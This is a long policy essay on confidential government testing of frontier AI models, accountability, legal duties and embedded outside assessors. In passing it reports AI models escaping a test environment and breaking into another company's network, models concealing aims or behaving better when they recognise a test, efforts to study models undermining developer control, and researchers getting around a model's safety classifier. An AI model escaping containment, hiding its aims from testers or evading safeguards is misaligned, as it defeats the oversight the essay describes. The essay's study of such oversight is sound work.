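Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the material, running the test and returning the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a less precise figure of "under two hours" for the run itself. By OpenMined's timings, reaching agreement took far longer than the computers' work, but a test with five questions is weak evidence of how long a full one would take.

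OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central milestone because neither side had put real secrets at risk. A second pilot, announced in August 2026, came closer. Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The nonprofit evaluator AVERI tested it with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own questions.

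That model ran on a single Nvidia processor, but the largest models need many machines working together. Engineers would have to encrypt the connections between those machines, schedule long tests across them, and make sure the timing of messages between chips did not reveal how the model works.

The second pilot also left gaps in trust. To show that its hidden code cannot send the questions out of the enclave, a developer has to build that code from operations the other side can inspect. Google found this too difficult for some of its software, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's own services also verified the enclave, so the testers had to rely partly on the company whose model they were testing. In their 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing speed does. The method also suits a fixed list of questions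 better than weeks of improvised attacks by experts, because both sides must approve the code before it runs.

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. The 2026 pilot supports this conclusion for small models and fixed questions, but the conclusion is premature for the largest unreleased models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use. Enclaves do weaken the case for keeping results from the public, because if hardware can protect the questions and the model, neither side needs to hide the score to protect them.

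### What each argument justifies withholding

These arguments are good reasons for a tester or developer to withhold test questions and some results, but much weaker reasons to hide how a test was arranged.

| Argument | Test questions | Results | Model's name | Length of access | Existence of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results could help attackers | Hazardous ones | Details of flaws that attackers could still use | Sometimes, before release | No | Rarely |
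| Developers need to protect trade secrets | No | Those that reveal the model's design | Until the launch | Until the launch | Until the launch |
| Governments use classified knowledge | Those based on it | Those that reveal it | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Developers speak more frankly in private | No | Private remarks, but not scores | No | No | No |
| Models must not train on the tests | Those still in use | Only answers that give away the questions | No | No | No |

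Three of the arguments support withholding test questions. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example from each biological benchmark, after removing dangerous details such as the name of a virus. Testers could also release harmless questions once they stop using them.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should at least report whether a model crossed a set threshold of dangerous ability. If security concerns prevent them from publishing more, they should give the detailed methods and results to government bodies such as AISI. This would avoid publishing details that could help attackers while still giving the public some information. Government testers can also publish alarming results. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI published its evaluation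 of Claude Mythos within a week of getting access, and warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure.

Before launch, a model's name and the fact that it is being tested can both be commercial secrets, because either could alert rivals to a new product. That reason no longer applies once the developer announces the model. The Frontier Model Forum would also withhold the name of an unreleased model if the findings could significantly increase biological risks, but it favours naming models that are already public.

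None of the five arguments justifies keeping the length of testers' access secret after launch. Disclosing that testers had a model for nine days would help readers judge how much to trust a reassuring result, and it would not help anyone build a weapon, copy the model or prepare for the next test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers might publish a similar figure, the number of hours they spent trying to improve a model's performance.

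Officials and developers stretch the case for confidentiality when they use the danger of publishing test questions to justify silence about the testing arrangements. AISI's code names for companies and test exercises are a sensible precaution while a model is secret. After the launch, AISI could publish the model's name and the test dates while keeping the questions secret. Even when a test is classified, officials can usually confirm that it took place without revealing which weapon or computer system it concerned.

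## The case that confidential tests lend approval without scrutiny

Announcing that a test took place while withholding the results can mislead people more than saying nothing. They may take the announcement as a sign that the government approves of the model, and stop asking for evidence. Critics object that a government lends its reputation to a product when nobody outside the government and the developer can check whether the product deserves it. They can make this argument even if they think the tests are good and the testers honest.

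### Who can demand an explanation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gave political scientists a standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

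Many kinds of openness fall short of accountability as Bovens defines it. Publishing information is not enough in itself, because no particular forum may be examining it. The actor must feel obliged to give an account and can't just choose what to tell. Some penalty must also be possible, though it can be as informal as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose it. An audit office, for instance, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

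In confidential testing, the developer gives an account to the testing body, which answers to its department and, through it, to legislators.

| Element of accountability | Developer to AISI or CAISI | AISI or CAISI to legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to explain | The developer takes part by choice | Officials answer for their budget and conduct, but may withhold results |
| Questions | Testers can ask about the model and its safeguards | Legislators can ask, often without having seen the results |
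| Judgement | Testers judge the model in private | Legislators can judge the body's general record, but hardly a particular test |
| Consequences | No known penalty under the agreements, though a government may have other powers | Legislators can press for changes to funding, leadership or remit |

A developer can refuse testing without explaining why. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and British officials had no power to demand its reasons. Ticong cited a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern at AISI and elsewhere in the British government.

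Bovens accepts that an actor can voluntarily take on an obligation to explain its conduct, as in a voluntary audit. A developer that hands over a model, answers the testers' questions and worries about its standing with the government is therefore accountable to AISI to some degree.

The critics have a stronger argument about the testing body itself. A minister can question AISI's director, so the department counts as a forum. But ministers created the testing programme and want it to succeed, which makes them poor judges of whether it works. A member of Parliament could ask how many models AISI had tested, but could not tell from the answer whether AISI had missed something dangerous.

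### How a test comes to stand in for evidence

Weak accountability would matter less if the public treated an unpublished test as no evidence at all. Critics fear that people treat it as a clearance, in four steps:

1. A developer mentions that a government body tested its model, without giving enough detail for readers to judge the test.
2. Readers conclude that the government found the model safe enough to release.
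3. Customers, journalists and legislators press less hard for public evidence, because they believe that someone qualified has already checked.
4. The testers notice the misunderstanding but cannot fully correct it without revealing what they found.

Confidential tests can lend approval without scrutiny even when everyone acts in good faith. A hospital buying an AI system has no laboratory of its own to test it, and relying on a government's experts is normally sensible.

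Parts of this process were visible in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users because it could not check which users were foreign nationals. It then trained a better classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

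Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It does not explain what the researchers tried, how long they spent or what they would have considered weak. It also says that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but does not attribute the figure to CAISI. The technology site Techopedia nevertheless reported that CAISI had "verified" it. CAISI may have done so in private, but Techopedia's account presents a company's figure as a government finding.

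The administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, pressing the company to release it first to a small group of approved organisations. CAISI tested the model further before its general release on 9 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) called it the first American frontier model "cleared for release through a federal review". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. That could mean CAISI found serious dangers and OpenAI removed them, or that the two sides adjusted some details.

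AlgeriaTech News advised companies that buy AI to ask suppliers whether a model had "cleared" government review before release. Buyers may have ignored this one publication's advice, but it shows how a test can become a selling point.

### What officials and testers have said

American officials have both encouraged and denied the idea that testing amounts to government approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Lutnick also wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. But when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government was giving that model a "green light", a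 White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

Journalists still had good reason to use the word "approval". It was accurate for Fable 5, because only the government could lift the export controls on that model. OpenAI had no comparable legal duty to hold back GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

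This strengthens the critics' case, because officials can influence a release without anyone having to defend the decision. If GPT-5.6 later caused serious harm, the White House could say that OpenAI had chosen to release it, and OpenAI could say that the government had tested it first.

Secrecy can also protect a decision that was too strict. Anthropic said several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If so, the government kept a product from customers for more than two weeks because of an ability they could get elsewhere. Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic did not mention, but the public cannot compare the two accounts.

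The testing bodies have been much more careful than Lutnick. Besides declining to label models safe, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) offered developers no guarantee that its feedback was accurate and took no responsibility for their release decisions in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). In their joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) similarly told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They also expected users to find ways around the model's safeguards that the testers had missed in their limited time.

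These disclaimers are clear, but they only help people who see them. The joint report put its warning on the first page of text, but someone who reads a developer's one-sentence mention of an unpublished test would have to know about the general disclaimer AISI posted in 2024.

A general disclaimer also can't correct a specific exaggeration. Suppose a developer announced that testers had found its safeguards strong, but left out a serious weakness they had also reported. To correct this, the testers would have to disclose a confidential finding, and they might lose access to the developer's next model. There is no evidence that Anthropic misrepresented CAISI, but its readers couldn't have told from the sentence if it had.

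The UK AI Security Institute does not certify models, but it lists public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. That is reasonable when people can read the results, but any extra confidence they get from a confidential test is based only on the institute's name.

### Research on audits that reassure

Researchers have made similar complaints about audits of AI systems. In what some call "audit-washing", a company gains a reputation for safety or fairness from an audit that was too narrow, too lenient or too vague to justify it.

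Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They consider external audits better, but only if auditors work to credible standards. AISI and CAISI are external to the companies, which partly answers this worry. But AISI admitted in 2024 that its field had almost no established standards of good practice, and when a test is confidential, outsiders cannot see which standard the testers used.

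Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) write in *AI auditing* that accountability requires assessing AI systems in a way that has consequences and reporting on their performance. A confidential test can have consequences, such as a repaired safeguard, but it leaves out the reporting. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a blog post, goes further and calls bias audits "legitimation theater" that may create a false sense that a problem has been dealt with. That criticism applies only partly to government testing, because an intelligence specialist has stronger reasons to find a cyber weapon than a consultant has to find faults that would embarrass a client.

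In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, the statement that CAISI found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong is fragile, because outsiders don't know what check to repeat.

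Seth and Sankarapu also argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden aim. A model that conceals an aim during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. Readers who take a government test as a general clearance are therefore trusting it to rule out hidden aims, which even a well-run behavioural test cannot do.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this kind of criticism of AISI in May 2024, after talking to dozens of people who work on AI testing. It found tests useful for exploring what a model can do but insufficient for deciding whether products built on it are safe. Safety depends on how people use the product, and AISI usually tested the model alone. AISI could normally send the model prompts but could not inspect its training data. Many testers said that current methods served companies better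 than they served regulators or the public. The institute's longer report, *Under the radar?* (2024), examined the methods in more detail. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* summarised the report's main conclusion, that other forms of governance are needed alongside tests.

The institute concluded that testing is meaningful only if regulators have the legal power to keep a product off the market. This goes too far, because users benefit when a private report leads a developer to fix a weakness, whether or not AISI could have blocked the model.

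The institute's later question about who decides what "safe AI" means is harder to answer. The institute put it to the British government as one of five tests for a future AI law, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Each developer currently applies its own standard, so readers are wrong to assume that AISI has approved a model.

### The coalition letter of September 2026

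On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework for testing covered frontier models. The first two signatories were Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that published the letter as ARI (2026), and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Others included left-leaning groups such as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, as well as the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. These groups rarely agree on how much the government should regulate, but they agreed that it should not regulate in private.

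The signatories accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions" of the framework for confidentiality or national security. But they claim that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also want members of Congress to have full access to the framework, since Congress is considering its own AI legislation.

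The letter's signatories want the testing framework published, but they do not ask for the results of tests on particular models. Publishing the framework would let outsiders judge the process, such as whether a developer can dispute a finding, but they would still have to trust the findings themselves. This limited request is easier to defend against the argument that results could help attackers, and it may explain why such different groups signed the same letter.

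Chris McGuire, whose objection to "secret, voluntary rules" Forlini reported, had also called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" a month earlier. When rules are both secret and voluntary, a developer could skip an inconvenient step and outsiders would not know that the step existed. Customers could at least see which developers follow voluntary rules if the rules were public, and an official could enforce secret rules if they were binding.

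The letter's signatories also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, entrench the big companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it. The evidence for this is mixed. Several smaller firms attended the White House meeting in August, and according to press reports, the framework exempts open-weight models.

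But an exemption could become a disadvantage if buyers follow AlgeriaTech News's advice. A small developer whose model never went through the process could not say that the model had "cleared" review, even if it was safe.

Anthropic's promises to the government in June illustrate the concern about capture. The company offered staff and computing power for government testing, as well as tests that officials could apply to other developers. CAISI has a small budget and could use the help, but a company that helps write the tests may come to shape what counts as safe for its competitors. Outsiders can't check for this unless they know who contributed each test. Anthropic itself asked in the same post for a transparent process and for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

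### Does private testing replace public evidence?

Supporters of confidential testing reply that it adds to public knowledge and removes none of it. If AISI and CAISI stopped testing in confidence, developers might withhold their models until release rather than allow public testing, which would leave everyone with less information. Confidential testing also doesn't prevent developers from publishing their own results or academics from testing models after release.

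*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends combining outside testing with public disclosure and whistleblower protection to remedy what it calls "systemic opacity" in the industry. This recommendation supports the reply as long as the disclosure takes place.

Some readers have also recognized that testing a model is not the same as clearing it. After Anthropic mentioned in 2024 that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, guessed that the testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. When the two institutes published their joint report on the model's upgraded version that autumn, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* used their findings to argue that AI safety was in an alarming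 state. But the forum writer was a specialist, and the Center for AI Policy had a published report to work from.

Several observations would help to show which side is right.

| Observation | If private tests add to public evidence | If they displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety reporting after government testing begins | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks, with mentions of the test in place of results |
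| Government reports as testing expands | Become more frequent | Become rarer |
| A developer overstates a result | The testers correct it in public | The testers stay silent |
| Readers learn that a government tested a model | They want as much evidence as before | They want less |

In Britain, AISI reported promptly on Claude Mythos, which fits the reply. In the United States, CAISI paused publishing, which left the public with less evidence. But officials ordered that pause, so it does not show that the public had grown complacent.

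The critics' least supported claim is that people demand less evidence after hearing that a model has been tested. Campaigners have kept asking for evidence, as the September letter and Protect Democracy's lawsuit show. Ordinary buyers may behave differently, and researchers could find out with a simple experiment. They would give three groups of buyers the same description of a model. The first group would see only the description, the second would also be told that CAISI had tested the model, and the third would be told about the test and shown the disclaimer from the 2024 joint report. Each group would then say how much more evidence it wanted before using the model at work. If only the second group asked for less than the first, developers could fix much of the problem by printing the disclaimer beside every mention of a government test. If the second and third groups both asked for less,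 a disclaimer would not be enough, and the case for publishing results would be considerably stronger.

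## The case for legal duties and outside assessors

A disclaimer beside every mention of a government test would help only while developers chose to print it. Some senators, campaigners and AI executives see this freedom to choose as the system's main fault. Developers can keep a model from testers and officials can stop publishing reports, and neither has to give a reason. Advocates of legal duties want public rules to replace these choices, and many also want outside assessors to do some of the checking.

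A law might require developers to publish the results of their own safety tests, or to let outsiders test their models. A stricter law would forbid a release until officials had approved it. The laws that the European Union, California and New York have passed do not require such approval, although opponents of regulation direct much of their criticism at that requirement.

### The senators' letter

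On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain how it decides that an AI model is too dangerous to sell. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly addressed their letter to six senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff. Warner's office published it the next day in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

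The senators acknowledged that officials may have had good security reasons for the export controls they imposed on Anthropic in June. But they objected that the administration had applied unpublished standards and settled the matter in private. They warned that customers who can't predict whether the government will suspend a model may avoid American models altogether and buy Chinese ones.

They concluded that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", and asked the administration to work with Congress on one. A president can quickly rewrite an executive order, but Congress has to vote in public to change a statute. A statute could also give companies rights they could enforce in court, which section 5 of Executive Order 14409 does not.

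The senators added nine questions and gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking, and under what legal authority. They also asked whether a company facing a decision against it would receive notice, could submit technical evidence and could appeal, and how long officials would take. Another question was how officials record the changes they ask developers to make to a model, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls.

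Settling most of these questions would protect developers more than the public. A company that wins an appeal can put its model back on sale, but its customers may never learn what the testers found. Involving independent experts would come closer to public scrutiny, because an expert from outside the NSA might notice a badly chosen threshold. At the end of October, well after the deadline, the White House was still refusing to release even the framework.

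### What the law requires now

The European Union has given its officials the strongest powers. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to reduce the risks.

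Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the office may test a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the company has obeyed the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

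Under Article 92, the AI Office can demand access to models that AISI and CAISI can only request. But the article doesn't guarantee access before release, and developers don't need the office's approval to launch a model. Officials can decide whether to publish their findings, and the Act requires them to protect trade secrets. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to have the model restricted or withdrawn.

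In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their systemic-risk models. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none who qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, which left it bound by the Act but not by the code's promise on outside evaluators.

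California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates what developers tell the public. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

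A developer can satisfy that last requirement by reporting that no outsiders took part, but it must do so publicly. It may black out trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that seriously exaggerated what a government test found could therefore break the law, although California's attorney general would need to learn what the testers really said.

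New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that Hochul negotiated, it closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest thing in either state's law to a rule that could block a release.

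### Bills and promises

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for Parliament, the British government promised to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI still had no statutory right of access, so Anthropic was free to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1.

Several proposals in Washington would replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service lists the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations before deployment but is mainly about discrimination by algorithms. It also lists a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest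 to making release conditional on testing. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

None of these was close to becoming law by December 2026. Bipartisan support has been hard to find. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, would not co-sponsor an AI bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Bills that have not passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have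 joined calls for a law, but Trump could veto it.

### Research centres as assessors

The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors could provide an outside check without waiting for Congress, because the Defense Department would designate them under the executive order. These laboratories work for a government sponsor over many years, under agreements that restrict their work for anyone else. Besides Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, the federation suggests centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark.

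It takes its division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud computing services. Under FedRAMP, a separate assessor examines a service's security and writes a report, and a government official then decides whether agencies may use the service. For AI, a research centre would assess the developer's model and report to the NSA, so officials would base their decision on an expert assessment they had not written. If they overruled the assessment and were wrong, a congressional committee could later request it and ask why they had overruled it.

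The proposal is based on FedRAMP, but improves on it by having the government fund the research centres. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies choose and pay their assessors, who therefore have a commercial reason to keep the companies happy. The proposal would make a secret decision more reliable, but would not open that decision to public scrutiny. The centres would be working on a classified benchmark, so the public would see little more than it does now, and developers could still decline to take part.

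### Assessors inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few outside assessors work inside their offices and see material the companies do not publish. Apollo Research, which specialises in AI safety testing, explains why it wanted this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Previously, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before launch. By then the developer's staff might have been using it for months, and it could already have done harm. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn by questioning the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

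Apollo gives the example of an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A test of the final version before release would have come too late to catch this. The same criticism applies to testing by AISI and CAISI when a developer gives them only a model that is almost ready to launch.

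Anthropic was the first to start. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded assessors in September, and on 15 October the company announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents them as a substitute for full disclosure. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so METR will examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, and the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

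The first reports appeared three weeks later, and they show what such access can achieve and how much can be removed under a redaction right. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. No government tester is known to have publicly disagreed with a developer about a threshold in this way.

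METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the related question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement let it redact anything that was not already public, a much broader right than the phrase "certain sensitive findings" suggests. In return, METR could reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, even though they can't check it.

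OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, has four assessors with narrower assignments:

- **Apollo Research** has six people in the company for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the developer's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its own work an essential part of the deal.
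- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is analysing them mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

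OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors could not read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

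Some of the publication terms also weaken the case for working inside the company. Transluce may study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish results about such models, which ordinary testing before release misses. Its full findings go instead to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

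| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, records and staff | Whatever the developer agrees to share, often including a reduced-safeguard version |
| Payment | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Public money |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can say so | OpenAI can request cuts; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect | Testers leave out sensitive material, with no duty to say how much |
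| Delay | First reports came three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask for time before publication | No fixed date for publication |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its own conclusions | Assessors write their own reports, within limits | Government bodies decide, and officials can order a pause |

The embedded assessors have better publication rights than the government testers, chiefly because they can tell readers what is missing. OpenAI's right to delay a report is reasonable when the report describes a flaw that attackers could use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI has less reason to hold back a finding that it monitors its models badly, since outsiders can't exploit that in the same way.

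Unlike these groups, government testers have classified knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers, and they don't need a developer's desks or computers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people, is socially too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that it isn't too friendly to criticise the company. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a hostile report, METR would have no legal way to regain access.

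### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei has asked Congress to turn some of these voluntary arrangements into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five elements for legislation:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- assessors embedded in each frontier laboratory
- a "speed limit" on using new models to build better ones
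- government power to slow or block risky training.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that it would be impractical and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

This goes beyond pre-deployment testing, because it covers models in training and in internal use. Anthropic has already adopted some of it. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is far less than the company wants the law to require of everyone. That fits Amodei's argument that competition stops any one company from slowing down much on its own, though a sceptic could answer that Anthropic has adopted only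 the less burdensome measures and left the rest to Congress.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, questioned the industry's motives before this plan appeared. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asks why laboratories that want to slow down need the government's permission. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he portrayed the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies, in effect accusing them of regulatory capture. He also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's much-publicised resignation that month was "orchestrated".

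Sacks has reason to ask who gains from regulation. A large company can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over far more sales than a small one, and Anthropic would already be familiar with rules that copied its own practice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is equally suspicious of a company that was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. But Karpf reaches the opposite conclusion, that the public should regulate the industry because commercial pressure rewards recklessness, and that it should not let Amodei design the rules.

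The risk of capture depends more on a law's details than on its supporters' motives. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most start-ups. A confidential draft from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Few small companies are likely to build a model that dangerous. The risk of capture is greater in the choice of assessors and tests, where a revenue threshold does not help. A law could reduce that risk by having a public body assign the assessors and by requiring disclosure of who wrote each test.

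Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had found little support outside Anthropic.

### The case against a government gate

People who reject capture as an explanation can still oppose giving officials power over releases. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will probably be blamed, while one who delays a useful model rarely will be, because nobody can identify the patients or businesses it would have helped. Officials therefore tend to ask for more tests. A government could also use this power to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

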